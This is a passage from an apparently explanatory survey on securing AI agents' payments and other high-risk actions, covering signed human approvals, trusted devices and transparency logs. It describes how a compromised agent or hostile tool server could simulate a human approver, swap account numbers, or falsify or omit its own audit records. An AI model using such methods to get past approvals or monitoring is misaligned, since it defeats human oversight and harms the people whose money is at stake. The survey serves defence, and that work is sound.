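| Confirmation in the agent's chat | The person replies "yes" | Independence from the agent |
| One-time code | The person enters a code | Binding to the action, and a signature that others can verify |
| MCP elicitation, in its form mode | A tool server asks the user a question through the client | A trusted card, and binding of the answer to an action |
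| CIBA, an existing sign-in standard | The person approves on a separate device | A signature over the details, which come from the system making the request |
| Microsoft's action-bound approval | The approval contains a digest of the whole action | The approver's own signature, and built-in limits on repeated requests |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published by Google | The person signs the purchase | In the sample card, a display that always distinguishes two payees |

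Changing the action after approval failed against Microsoft's design, and every binding attack the researchers ran against the payment checks in Google's AP2 failed too. AP2 gives each payee a fixed identifier, but its sample card displays a name that the merchant chooses. Two merchants could therefore look the same to the person even though the signature distinguishes them. An app developer could fix this without changing the protocol.

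Under MCP's specification, developers should already use a different mode for sensitive requests, so its entry in the table describes more a misuse that the protocol allows than a failure to do what it claims. The researchers tested sample code and documented features on their own machines, not live services. They also wrote both the attacks and Agent Step-Up, the design that withstood nearly all of them, so an outside tester might find attacks they did not consider.

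In a separate audit of ten programs for running agents, they found none that produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

### A proposed format for signed approvals

To check the person's signature itself, an endpoint has to know what the person signed and where to find the right public key. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, Inc., and the draft describes that company's protocol. The draft's header gives its intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream, and it has no standing as a standard.

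This method also starts with a canonical description of one action and its SHA-256 hash. In the draft's example, an agent tries to release a bank transfer of $2.4 million. The description gives the kind of action, the target system, the amount, the currency and the agent's name. It includes a hash of the recipient's account number instead of the number itself, which keeps the number private but ties the approval to it. The bank must be able to recompute that hash.

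Each approver signs a second document, the authorization context. It contains the action hash, the policy that requires approval, the approver's identifier, a nonce and the address of the endpoint that should accept the approval. The address prevents a relay from taking an approval meant for one bank and using it at another. The example requires two approvers and gives them 15 minutes.

The draft recommends that approvers sign with a passkey after a fingerprint or PIN check. It also allows keys stored in ordinary software, which give less assurance. Some older systems hold the key themselves and sign on the approver's behalf. Schrock requires those approvals to be labeled and advises endpoints to treat them as a statement from the system operator, not as the approver's signature.

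The endpoint looks up the public keys in a directory that the approver's organisation signs. Controlling this directory is as important as controlling the keys, because a hostile operator who can't forge Jordan Chen's signature could still register a new key under Chen's name and sign with that. The draft therefore requires that either the organisation control the directory's signing key or someone other than the operator confirm every new entry.

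Before acting, the endpoint recomputes the action hash, checks the signatures and expiry times, and confirms that the approval names the endpoint's own address. It also determines independently who must approve, because a hostile relay could otherwise present valid signatures from the wrong people. If the tool server has changed Moreau Printing's account number in the description, the recomputed hash will not match the one in the signed context. The payment service must also pay only the account in the approved description, because a genuine approval attached to a different payment request would pass every signature check.

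After the action, the approval becomes part of a receipt that an auditor can check without a network connection. The auditor needs the receipt, the public key of the log that recorded it, and either the approvers' keys or a trusted copy of the directory's root hash. The check has six steps:

1. Recompute the action hash from the description.
2. Confirm that each signed context contains this hash and names a different approver.
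3. Verify each signature with a key that was valid when the context was issued.
4. Confirm that enough people approved and that the agent was not one of them.
5. Verify the log's signed proof that it contains the receipt.
6. Confirm that the approval and the action fell within the permitted time.

As with capability tokens, an offline check cannot show whether an approval was revoked after it was signed. It also cannot show whether another endpoint has already accepted the same approval, so two bank branches with separate records could each accept it once.

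Two programs can compute different hashes for the same action if they write its numbers differently. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's software writes some decimal numbers in a form particular to Python. Three of five sample numbers would have had different hashes in a program written in another language. The mismatch would cause a valid approval to fail, which is inconvenient but safe. Schrock's format does not accept decimal numbers, so the amount in the example appears as text. It also rejects any description that contains the same field twice, because two programs might read different values from it.

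Evidence that the format works is still limited. Three reference programs for checking receipts agree with one another, but they come from the same project. A separately written program passed 164 tests from an earlier test set in July 2026. The procedure for checking an approval before an action is newer, and only one program implements it. Formal models cover parts of the protocol, including replay and approval by the agent itself, but not the internal workings of passkeys or how accurately a program reads its input.

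### What a valid signature leaves unproved

In the first version of the draft, from June 2026, Schrock wrote that a receipt binds "a named, accountable human approver" to an action. By August the draft claimed only that a receipt binds a registered key to the action. The newer wording is more accurate because the receipt cannot show who was holding the phone, and the link between a key and a person depends on whoever maintains the directory.

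A signature also does not prove what the person saw. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the protocol. Someone may sign the hash of one payment while the screen describes another, and a person cannot tell from the hash which payment it covers. The draft lets an endpoint require evidence of the text that the signing software prepared for display. This evidence can reveal a mismatch between the text and the action, but it does not show whether the text reached the screen or whether the person understood it.

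It can also be uncertain when a signature was made. Someone who steals a key in December can sign an approval dated October, and an auditor can't detect the false date from the signature alone. The auditor would need independent evidence that the approval existed before the theft, such as an earlier log entry.

Even an attentive person whose screen shows the action accurately can approve a bad one. Suppose someone sends a forged invoice with Moreau Printing's name and the forger's account number. The card shows that account number, the person sees that it matches the invoice and signs, and the payment service verifies the signature and pays the forger. No relay changed anything, and the person authorized that exact payment. Kodathala and colleagues' threat model excludes harmful actions that a person knowingly approves, and Schrock does not claim that a receipt shows an action to be safe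 or legal.

For similar reasons, Schrock describes a receipt as evidence, not authorization. The payment service still has to apply its own rules and can refuse a payment that the customer has validly signed, for example if the account belongs to a known fraudster or is not in Moreau Printing's name.

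## Which devices can carry an approval past a compromised computer

Agent Step-Up collects approvals on the user's phone, on the assumption that no attacker controls it. Other services email a one-time code, or ask the user to touch a security key or tap a button in an app. Breckenridge and colleagues worked out which of these methods a service can rely on when the agent controls the user's computer. In their tests on a wallet service, a shopping site and a coding tool, agents built on many current models got past the existing approval steps.

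Research has proved that no approval method is secure if every message passes through the compromised computer. The same work specifies exactly what a separate device has to provide.

### Parties and channels

The model has a human *H*, a platform *P* and a service *S*. The agent fully controls the platform, and the service is honest. In the invoice example, *S* is the payment service, and *P* is the person's laptop and all the relays, because every message between the person and the service passes through them. Some versions add a trusted entity *T*, which is honest and outside the agent's control. *T* could be a phone, a hardware wallet (a small device that holds cryptocurrency keys), secure hardware inside the laptop or a bank branch that the person visits.

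Each channel runs in one direction and has one of four types.

| Channel | Can the attacker read messages? | Can the attacker insert messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

The attacker can also delay or drop messages on any channel.

A protocol begins with enrolment, in which the service obtains a key for checking approvals. Later, the service asks the person to approve a particular message, such as "pay 480 euros to this account", and receives a proof. The researchers require two properties. Completeness means the service accepts the proof if everyone is honest and the person approves. Without this requirement, a service that refused everything would count as secure. Approval binding means that, whatever the agent does, the service accepts a proof for a message only if the person was shown that message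 and approved it. The agent may also interfere with enrolment, so a protocol that lets the agent register its own key does not satisfy approval binding.

This way of mapping parties and channels comes from earlier work on online banking and internet voting. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) shows when a person can communicate securely with a server through a compromised computer. Breckenridge and colleagues adopted its framework and, with small changes, its impossibility argument.

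### Why the computer alone is not enough

Suppose there is no trusted entity and somebody proposes a complete protocol. The agent can defeat it as follows:

1. The agent runs a simulated person on the platform, which follows the same instructions as the real one.
2. During enrolment, the platform gives the simulation every message meant for the person and treats its replies as the person's.
3. The agent requests a payment to the attacker, and the simulation approves.
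4. The payment service now has exactly the messages it would have received if a real person had approved. Because the protocol is complete, the service has to accept.
5. The real person never saw a request, so the protocol does not have approval binding.

The simulation works because the real person starts with no secret and learns everything through the platform. Even the ability to do cryptography in their head would not help, because the agent can follow the same instructions. A code sent to an inbox that the agent can read would not help either.

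In principle, a person could approve an action without a trusted device by typing a secret the computer does not know, much like a password. Basin and colleagues showed that this can provide a secure channel if the person and the server already share two secrets. The person types one to communicate the other to the server. The computer sees whatever the person types, so each secret works only once. Few people could memorise a new secret for every approval, so they would read it from a printed sheet, which Basin and colleagues count as a trusted device.

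In some internet voting systems, the election authority sends each voter a sheet with a random code next to each candidate, and the voter types the code for one of them. A compromised computer cannot work out which candidate the code represents, and it cannot switch the vote to another candidate without that candidate's code. A bank could similarly print a code for each of a customer's regular suppliers, but the computer could still change the payment amount, and the sheet would not work for unlisted suppliers.

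### The exact condition

To approve arbitrary actions, the person needs a more capable device. Write ℓ(*A*→*B*) for the type of the channel from *A* to *B*, and abbreviate the types as auth, conf and sec. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that a complete protocol with approval binding exists if and only if

(i) ℓ(*T*→*H*) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(*H*→*T*) ∈ {auth, sec}, and

(ii) ℓ(*S*→*T*) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(*T*→*S*) ∈ {auth, sec}.

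The device must be able to either show the person information that the agent cannot read or receive input from the person that the agent cannot forge. It must also be able to either receive a message from the service that the agent cannot read or send the service a message that the agent cannot forge.

If condition (i) fails, the agent can read everything the device shows and simulate a person's responses. If condition (ii) fails, the agent can also simulate the device and enrol the simulated device's key with the service.

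The other direction was proved by constructing protocols. To enrol over an authentic channel, the device generates a key pair and sends the public key to the service. If the device can only receive confidential messages, the service sends it a secret key, which the device uses to sign its public key.

Approval is simplest when the person can enter the action on the device in a way the agent cannot forge. The device then signs what the person entered. If the device has only a private display, it shows the action with a new random code, and the person types both into the compromised computer. The computer passes them to the device, which signs the action if the code matches. The agent sees the code only after the person has approved the action, and the code cannot then be used for any other action.

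Basin and colleagues had already described a similar procedure for a small device that shares a key with the server. To pay the invoice this way, the person types the payment into the computer, which passes it to the device. The device displays the payment and a code it computes from the payment and the shared key. If the details are correct, the person types the code into the computer, which sends it to the bank with the payment. If the computer has changed the account number, the device shows the changed number, and the person can withhold the code. Basin and colleagues verified the procedure with Tamarin, the program that Kodathala and colleagues later used for Agent Step-Up.

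In the 2015 model, however, any direct channel between the device and the person or the server is secure, and the device may share keys with the server in advance. The model therefore treats all devices with the same connections as equivalent. Breckenridge and colleagues give each channel its own type and assume no shared keys, so they can distinguish a bank's card reader from a security key.

The proofs assume that nobody can forge a signature or guess a random value, so they give no numerical probability of a successful attack. The model also contains only one person and one device, so a real service would need another way to establish whose device it was enrolling.

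### Displays, buttons and keys

A service cannot observe a channel's type directly, so Breckenridge and colleagues derive it from the device's display, input and key. They count a property only if the service can get evidence of it.

A display is trusted if the agent cannot show the person a false request that seems to come from the device. The screen of a separate hardware wallet is trusted, but a browser tab on the compromised laptop is not, because the agent could copy its appearance exactly. A display is private if the agent cannot read it. Phone screens are often not private, because accessibility tools can read other apps.

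An input is trusted if software cannot fake it. The touchscreen of an agent-controlled phone is untrusted because the accessibility tools the agent uses can tap and type. For example, the Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* bars phone makers from letting any component that the Android kernel (the core of the operating system) can control send a signal on a trusted button's wire.

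A button conveys only "yes", so it is useful only with a trusted display. Without one, the agent could show one payment while the device signs another, and the person's press would approve the wrong one. A keypad avoids this problem because the person enters the action itself. Condition (i) therefore holds for a device with a private display, a trusted keypad, or both a trusted display and a trusted button.

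Condition (ii) depends on whether the key is attested. An attested key comes with a manufacturer's signature showing that the device generated the key and how the device protects it. Without this evidence, the service can't distinguish the device's key from one the agent made.

### People who hand approval to the agent

So far, this section has assumed that the person is honest, meaning they use the device as intended and keep its secrets from the agent. But people tire of approving requests, and some may want to blame the agent for a payment they intended. Breckenridge and colleagues call a method strong if the agent cannot approve alone even when the person tries to let it, and weak if it is secure only when the person is honest.

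A strong method requires a key that the person cannot export or otherwise let the agent use. Many cryptocurrency wallets don't meet this requirement because they can display a recovery phrase, which anyone can use to recreate the key. The person also must not be able to turn off a fingerprint requirement or permanently connect the screen to the agent.

A customer whose payment to Moreau Printing goes to a thief has no reason to help the agent, so a weak method would be enough to guard against that fraud. Strong methods matter when the service does not trust the customer's account of what happened, or when a rule requires human oversight. Even with a strong method, the person can approve a harmful action or approve without reading, but they cannot plausibly claim that the agent approved it.

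The researchers assume that an agent cannot physically press a button or present a finger. A determined person could build a machine to press the button, or give the device to someone else. Only a biometric check at every approval would stop that other person from approving actions.

### Which devices pass

The table gives the researchers' classification, with a "pass" in the last column for strong methods.

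| Device or method | Deciding reason | Honest person | Person who delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a token with a screen and keypad | Trusted, private screen; PIN entered on the device; attested key that cannot leave it | Pass | Pass |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax wallet with a special app | A secure chip protects the screen, the input and an attested key | Pass | Pass |
| Handheld reader with a bank card | The person can give the agent use of the card and PIN | Pass | Fail |
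| Security key without a screen | It cannot show what it is signing | Fail | Fail |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Attested key and fingerprint check, but it relies on an intact operating system | Pass | Pass |
| World app, which proves that its user is a unique person | Software can fake the tap that confirms a request | Fail | Fail |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | The service gets no evidence that the phone holds the key | Fail | Fail |
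| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | The secret appears on the computer at enrolment, and the code does not identify the action | Fail | Fail |
| Code by text message or email | The agent may be able to read the code, and no key is involved | Fail | Fail |

The handheld card readers that banks have issued for years would work well in the invoice example. In the mode studied, the customer inserts the card, types the PIN and the payment details on the reader, and copies the resulting code to the computer. The code depends on the details typed, so the bank would notice if the tool server had changed the account number. The card's key has no attestation, but the bank installed it and delivered the card itself. Only the issuing bank has this assurance, so another company could not use the card for its own approvals.

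Security keys such as YubiKeys hold attested cryptographic keys that cannot leave the hardware, and software cannot fake a touch. But the person has to rely on the compromised computer to describe the action, so a device that is good for logging in may be unsuitable for approving a payment.

The phone apps' failures are less fundamental. Duo gives the service no evidence of where the key is. A service that trusted Duo to check this, display the text faithfully and report the answer honestly could obtain strong approval on Android, but it could not verify any of this. The World app would pass for some actions if a draft specification were adopted and services required the new evidence it provides. Breckenridge and colleagues assessed both apps largely from documentation because the source code is closed. They also applied the criteria to their own app, so an independent assessment would be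 useful, especially of how much trust a phone's display deserves.

Few people own a device that passes. Banks and companies issue the Talisman to their customers. People buy Ledger wallets mainly for cryptocurrency, and no app that ships with them provides the necessary signature.

### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues therefore built Countersign, a prototype for Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets. On Android, the app creates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and sends the service the public key with certificates that lead back to Google. The certificates show that the key cannot leave the hardware, that the genuine app created it and that every use requires a biometric check. Google's Play Integrity service separately reports whether the phone's operating system is unmodified and whether the app matches the version on Google Play.

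When the payment service needs an approval, the app displays the service's description of the action. The person confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the phone signs exactly the text on the screen. The app prevents other apps from drawing over this text and gets a new Play Integrity statement for each approval.

Suppose the tool server has changed the account number on the Moreau Printing invoice. The payment service describes the request it received, so the phone shows the attacker's account number. If the attacker changes the description back to the correct number on its way to the phone, the phone will sign a different text from the one the service sent, and the service will reject the signature. The fraud succeeds only if the person approves the attacker's account number.

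The core of the prototype is about 1,000 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app. It ran on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex, and the service verified the manufacturers' real certificates each time. These trials show that existing hardware can support the design, but they did not test how well the design resists attack.

The service has to change too, because it must request and verify the signatures. Protecting files on the person's own computer would require a separate local service that the agent could not reach.

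Countersign does not let people back up their keys, since they could give a backup to the agent. Someone who loses a phone has to enrol a new one, and the service must make sure that the new phone is the customer's and not an attacker's. The researchers suggest starting enrolment from a session that the customer opened before the agent took control, or having the device collect biometric data.

### What phone makers would have to provide

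The secure hardware in an Android phone can confirm that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen. Countersign relies on the operating system to connect the two. An attacker who took over the kernel while the phone was running could break that connection, and the phone might not detect this because it measures the system only at startup.

The iPhone version requires the service to trust more things it cannot check. Apple's attestation does not show whether the phone is jailbroken (had its operating system's restrictions removed). It also cannot show that the signing key requires a biometric check, so the service has to rely on the app for that information. Apple issues the attestation only once, at enrolment, whereas Google provides a new statement for every approval. The researchers therefore call the iPhone version strong only if the operating system is intact.

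Android once offered Protected Confirmation, in which a protected part of the phone displayed the request and signed a statement that the user had approved it. Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes the result as highly reliable even if an attacker has compromised Android or its kernel. But Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* warns that the feature needs dedicated hardware and may not always be available.

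According to *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a change to Android's source code reproduced by OmniROM, the feature did not spread because each phone maker had to maintain a substantial amount of its own display code in the protected area, with no shared version to build on, and because few app developers used the feature. *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* instead recommends keys that require the user to authenticate, which are more common but "less secure than Trusted UI", Android's name for the protected display.

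A later change, OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, removed the deprecation notices, describing them as inadvertent and partial. This makes the feature's formal status less clear, but does not increase the number of phones with the required hardware. Breckenridge and colleagues treat the feature as deprecated. They ask phone makers to provide a protected confirmation screen and attestation that lets services verify that a key requires a biometric check.

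A Ledger wallet has its own screen, and the agent cannot run code on the wallet. The Countersign version for Ledger therefore does not depend on a phone's operating system. It still depends on Ledger's hardware and certificates, and the customer has to buy and carry another device.

### When a second device makes no difference

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the phone in their own tests of Agent Step-Up, which seems to contradict the impossibility result. They compared the full design with a version in which trusted code displayed the same approval card on the agent's machine, without a phone or a signature. Attacks succeeded equally often against both versions in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo comparison.

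The three exceptions arose because only the phone version let the approver also allow similar future actions. This option reduced successful attacks from 20 to 0 percent for a simulated approver who read the important details but sometimes missed a change. It increased them from 30 to 70 percent for one who often approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

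The results are compatible because the attacker in these experiments controlled the agent but never the machine's display. In Breckenridge and colleagues' terms, the confirmation code was already a trusted entity, though it was on the same machine. If the attacker had controlled that code too, nothing on the machine would have been outside the agent's reach, and the impossibility argument would have applied. Kodathala and colleagues make the same point when they call the two versions equal "by construction".

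The number of devices therefore matters less than whether the agent can reach the one that handles the approval. Secure hardware in a laptop could be enough if it controlled its own display and input, as Android Protected Confirmation was meant to do within a single phone. An ordinary confirmation window offers much less protection. The fake tool servers that Apiiro found installed malware that replaced payment addresses on the user's own computer, and malware with enough access could also alter the window.

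Unlike the version on the agent's machine, the phone in Agent Step-Up also produces a signature that others can check later. The experiments measured only whether attacks succeeded, so their results do not reflect this advantage.

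## Transparency logs and signed receipts

A signature can settle a dispute only if someone has kept it. If the Moreau Printing payment goes to a thief, the main evidence may be the tool server's success message and the orchestrator's log, and an attacker might be able to edit both. Figuera (2026) objects in *Notarized Agents* that commercial products for monitoring agents all collect their records from the agent, its runtime or a proxy in the operator's infrastructure. A compromised agent can therefore omit, change or invent entries about its own conduct.

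A record that no single relay can alter makes misuse easier to discover. If the mail service had given postmark-mcp's users a reliable list of recipients, they could have seen an unfamiliar address on it after the first copied email. Such a record also helps assign responsibility, because without one the customer, the bank and the tool server's operator each have only their own version of events. A transparency log is such a record. Anyone with access can check it, and its operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or remove them.

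### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

The simplest protection against tampering is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorization gateway that keeps its audit log this way. Someone who controls the whole database can still rewrite the log and recompute all the hashes, and Kodathala acknowledges that this is detectable only if the latest hash is also stored elsewhere. Checking an old entry is also slow, because the reader has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end.

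A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. Suppose a log has eight entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₈. The log hashes neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, until one hash remains:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), and likewise *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈

*h*₁₂₃₄ = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄) and *h*₅₆₇₈ = H(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈)

root = H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈)

The operator signs the root and the number of entries. If the eighth entry records the invoice payment, a reader who has that entry and the signed root needs only three more hashes to check that the log contains it. These hashes, *h*₇, *h*₅₆ and *h*₁₂₃₄, are called an inclusion proof. The reader computes *h*₈ from the entry, combines it with *h*₇ to get *h*₇₈, combines that with *h*₅₆ to get *h*₅₆₇₈, and combines that with *h*₁₂₃₄ to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the log contains the entry.

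Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design in which a proof for 80 million events took 3 kilobytes.

### Consistency proofs and witnesses

The root changes whenever the log grows, so a reader also needs to know that the new version still contains everything in the old one. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆), and the root for eight entries is H(*h*₁₂₃₄, H(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈)). The log supplies a consistency proof, which here consists of *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈, and the reader computes both roots from it. If the results match the saved root and the new one, the first six entries are unchanged. An operator who had altered the third entry could not feasibly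 find hashes that give both roots.

A dishonest operator could instead keep two trees. The person might see one in which the eighth entry is a payment to Moreau Printing, while the bank's auditor sees one in which it is a payment to the attacker. Every proof would be valid within its own tree. The person and the auditor could discover the deception by comparing roots, but they might never have a reason to contact each other.

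Witnesses make this comparison for everyone. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. If readers require signatures from four of five witnesses, any two accepted roots share at least three witnesses. An honest witness never signs conflicting histories, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses to show two readers conflicting histories. Witnesses check only that the log has kept its history, not whether its entries are true.

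### Certificate Transparency, Rekor and SCITT

These methods first came into wide use with Certificate Transparency. A browser accepts a website as genuine because a certificate authority has issued a certificate for it. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked might issue an attacker a certificate for a bank's website. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request.

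Browsers give certificate authorities a strong reason to log certificates. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* explains that certificates missing from the logs already triggered warnings, and that Chrome's policy required authorities to log every certificate by 15 June 2026.

Certificate Transparency logs are moving to a cheaper design that stores them as static files. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, would stop adding to its older logs in November 2025 and shut them down in February 2026. Let's Encrypt now runs only the newer kind, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* puts the cost of one such log at about $10,000 a year and reports that a first small independent operator has joined. Lower costs could make the system harder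 to corrupt by allowing more organisations to run logs.

Rekor is the equivalent log for Sigstore's software signatures. When a release workflow signs a package, Rekor records the workflow and its repository. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announces that the second version is ready for general use. This version also uses the static-file design and, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, has built-in witnessing. The first version is in maintenance mode.

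SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) extends the idea to signed statements of any kind. In June 2026, the IETF published its architecture as a standards-track document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a log service, which verifies the signature, applies its published rules for accepting entries, adds the statement to the log and returns a signed inclusion proof. This proof, called a receipt in SCITT, shows only that the log contains the statement, whereas a receipt for an agent's action also describes the action. The standard covers only software supply chains, so using it for agents requires further specifications.

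### Receipts for an agent's actions

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents, requires a receipt to include the action and its parameters, the person and agent involved, the policy decision, any approver, the outcome and a signature that others can verify offline. A receipt's value depends mainly on who writes it, because a hostile relay can fill in every field and sign the result.

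The operator's side often writes the log. Kodathala's gateway records each decision to allow or deny a tool call. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026), the software between the model and its tools signs each permitted request and adds the accepted ones to a Merkle tree. The paper's threat model excludes fully compromised runtimes and malicious verification servers, so its results provide little evidence about security against a hostile relay. *Right to History* moves the log to the owner's computer, where a system called PunkGo records the agent's actions, but this works only if the agent runs there.

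In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives the agent's request writes the receipt. The agent's access token contains the owner's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key. After carrying out or refusing the request, the service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it and sends it to a public log. The owner finds the receipt by searching the log for a hash of the token. A compromised agent cannot forge a receipt because it does not have the service's signing key.

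The log also helps expose backdated signatures, because someone who steals a key cannot choose when the log adds an entry. Sello therefore rejects any receipt logged after the service's key was revoked, whatever date the receipt gives. Receipts forged between the theft and the revocation still pass.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. These figures come from a simulated log on the same machine and exclude network delays. Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that none of them has all four of Sello's main properties, though he chose the properties himself. More usefully, the comparison shows that most of the others leave the signing key with the agent's operator.

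Several Internet-Drafts adapt SCITT to agents. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator writes the record and an independent custodian runs the log. The custodian can prevent later changes, but the operator can still submit a false record. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes recording the decision to allow, deny or question an action before the request is sent. In *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), the record covers what the agent did, including attempts that a control blocked, and distinguishes sending a request from observing its result. For example, a tool server could truthfully record that it had sent a payment request without knowing whether the bank had paid. None of these drafts is an adopted standard.

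### Logs of tool definitions

Logs could also record what a tool server offers. A tool's definition gives the model the tool's name, purpose and arguments, and a server can change the definition after a customer has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol has no immutable record of such changes.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and found no tool definitions in any of their 72,606 version records. The registry records each server's description, packages and network address. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6 percent had changed silently, for example with a rewritten description but the same package names. More worrying for authorization, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name.

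Most of these changes may be harmless, since developers often rewrite descriptions and change hosting companies. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding, but this does not show that the changes were malicious. Kraishan's scanner was also correct in only 56 percent of the findings checked by hand.

*ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign each version of a tool definition and that users approve the tool again after any change. A dishonest provider could still sign two different definitions and show them to different customers. A shared log would expose this if customers accepted only definitions that appeared in it.

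*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) suggests a transparency log to which servers would submit their tool definitions when they are deployed. Of the 76 servers Sohail could reach, 63 required a login before showing their tools, so outsiders could not inspect the definitions. A log would make the definitions visible without giving anyone access to the tools. Sohail offers this as a direction for future design and has not tested it.

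The table compares who would control the main kinds of record.

| Record | Who writes the entry | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Kodathala's audit chain | The authorization gateway | Anyone with access to the gateway's records, and a copy of the latest hash from elsewhere to detect a full rewrite |
| Jamshidi and colleagues' request log | Software between the model and its tools | The system's operators and outside auditors |
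| PunkGo | Software on the owner's computer | The owner |
| Sello | The service that receives the request | The owner, who alone can read the contents |
| Emirdag's execution record | The agent's operator | Auditors with access to the independent custodian's log |
| Sohail's proposed definition log | The tool server's operator | Companies deciding whether to connect agents to the server |

A log of definitions would miss a server that changes its behaviour without changing its definition. *ProbeID* (2026) tested 59 tools from servers pinned to exact versions, and found that a day later the behaviour of four had changed by more than their normal variation. Three of the four belonged to a weather service, whose answers are expected to change. The experiment shows that pinning a version does not stop a tool's output from changing, although it did not find an attack. The hostile server in the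 invoice example could replace account numbers while keeping its definition word for word.

### The missing record of the original instruction

Suppose the payment service logs a receipt for the 480 euros with the attacker's account number. The entry is accurate, so someone can detect the fraud only by comparing it with the person's original request.

If only the tool server is hostile, the orchestrator could supply the other record by logging the tool call before sending it. The two entries would then have different account numbers. The server's operator might claim that the orchestrator sent the wrong number, so the orchestrator should also sign each request. An investigator could then ask the operator for a signed request containing the attacker's account number. If the operator couldn't produce one, the server would be responsible for the change.

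A hostile orchestrator could log the attacker's account number as part of the person's original instruction. The entries for the instruction and the action would then match, and the log would appear to show that the person had authorized the action. To prevent this, a device outside the orchestrator's control has to sign an instruction that includes the intended account number. The device can send the log entry through the orchestrator if the device then checks the inclusion proof and the witness signatures, which the orchestrator cannot forge.

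Sello would need changes to handle this example. It treats MCP tool servers as services that write receipts, so the hostile server could sign a receipt for a payment to Moreau Printing. The payment service would have to write a receipt too. But under MCP's rules, the tool server uses a separate token with the payment service. That token might not contain the person's encryption key, and the person might not have the copy of it needed to find the receipt. Figuera assumes that at least one service is honest, but here the honest service would also need a way to get the receipt to the person.

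### False, missing and unread entries

Even a complete log may reveal a fraudulent payment only after the money has gone. Other harms, such as sending a confidential email to a stranger, are even harder to undo.

An accurate log can also contain entries for malicious events. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. The TanStack attacker's packages had valid provenance, so a log entry for it would have been correct. The client-side log that Liu and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, because it recorded whatever the router delivered.

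Missing entries are harder to notice than false ones. If an agent uses a service that does not issue receipts, Sello has no record of that use, and the owner cannot tell whether the agent did anything. As of May 2026, no service had adopted Sello, and Figuera acknowledges that services have no inherent incentive to do so. Certificate authorities face browser warnings if they leave certificates out of the logs, but payment services and mail providers face no comparable penalty.

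The log's operator can also leave out entries when answering a search. If it returns ten of an owner's twenty receipts, all ten inclusion proofs will still be valid. Figuera suggests three remedies. The operator could sign a statement that the results are complete up to a certain log size, the owner could download and search the whole log, or services could register each receipt in several independent logs. Sello's first version does not guarantee completeness.

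Public logs also create privacy problems. Sello encrypts each receipt, but anyone can see which service signed it and a hash of the agent's token. An observer could count how often the agent used a particular bank with that token. Any relay that has handled the token can compute the hash and find the receipts, though it cannot read them. Permanent records can also conflict with a person's legal right to have data erased. To allow erasure, Kodathala's gateway clears the encrypted contents of an entry but keeps the entry, which leaves the hash chain intact.

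A transparency log loses much of its security value if nobody monitors it, according to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025). The firm has been improving rekor-monitor, a program that alerts software maintainers when someone uses their signing identity. Maintainers usually know whether to expect a release, but a person whose agent makes hundreds of tool calls a day would need software to compare every receipt with the original instructions. An attacker who controlled that software could suppress its alerts.

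### Requiring proof before the endpoint acts

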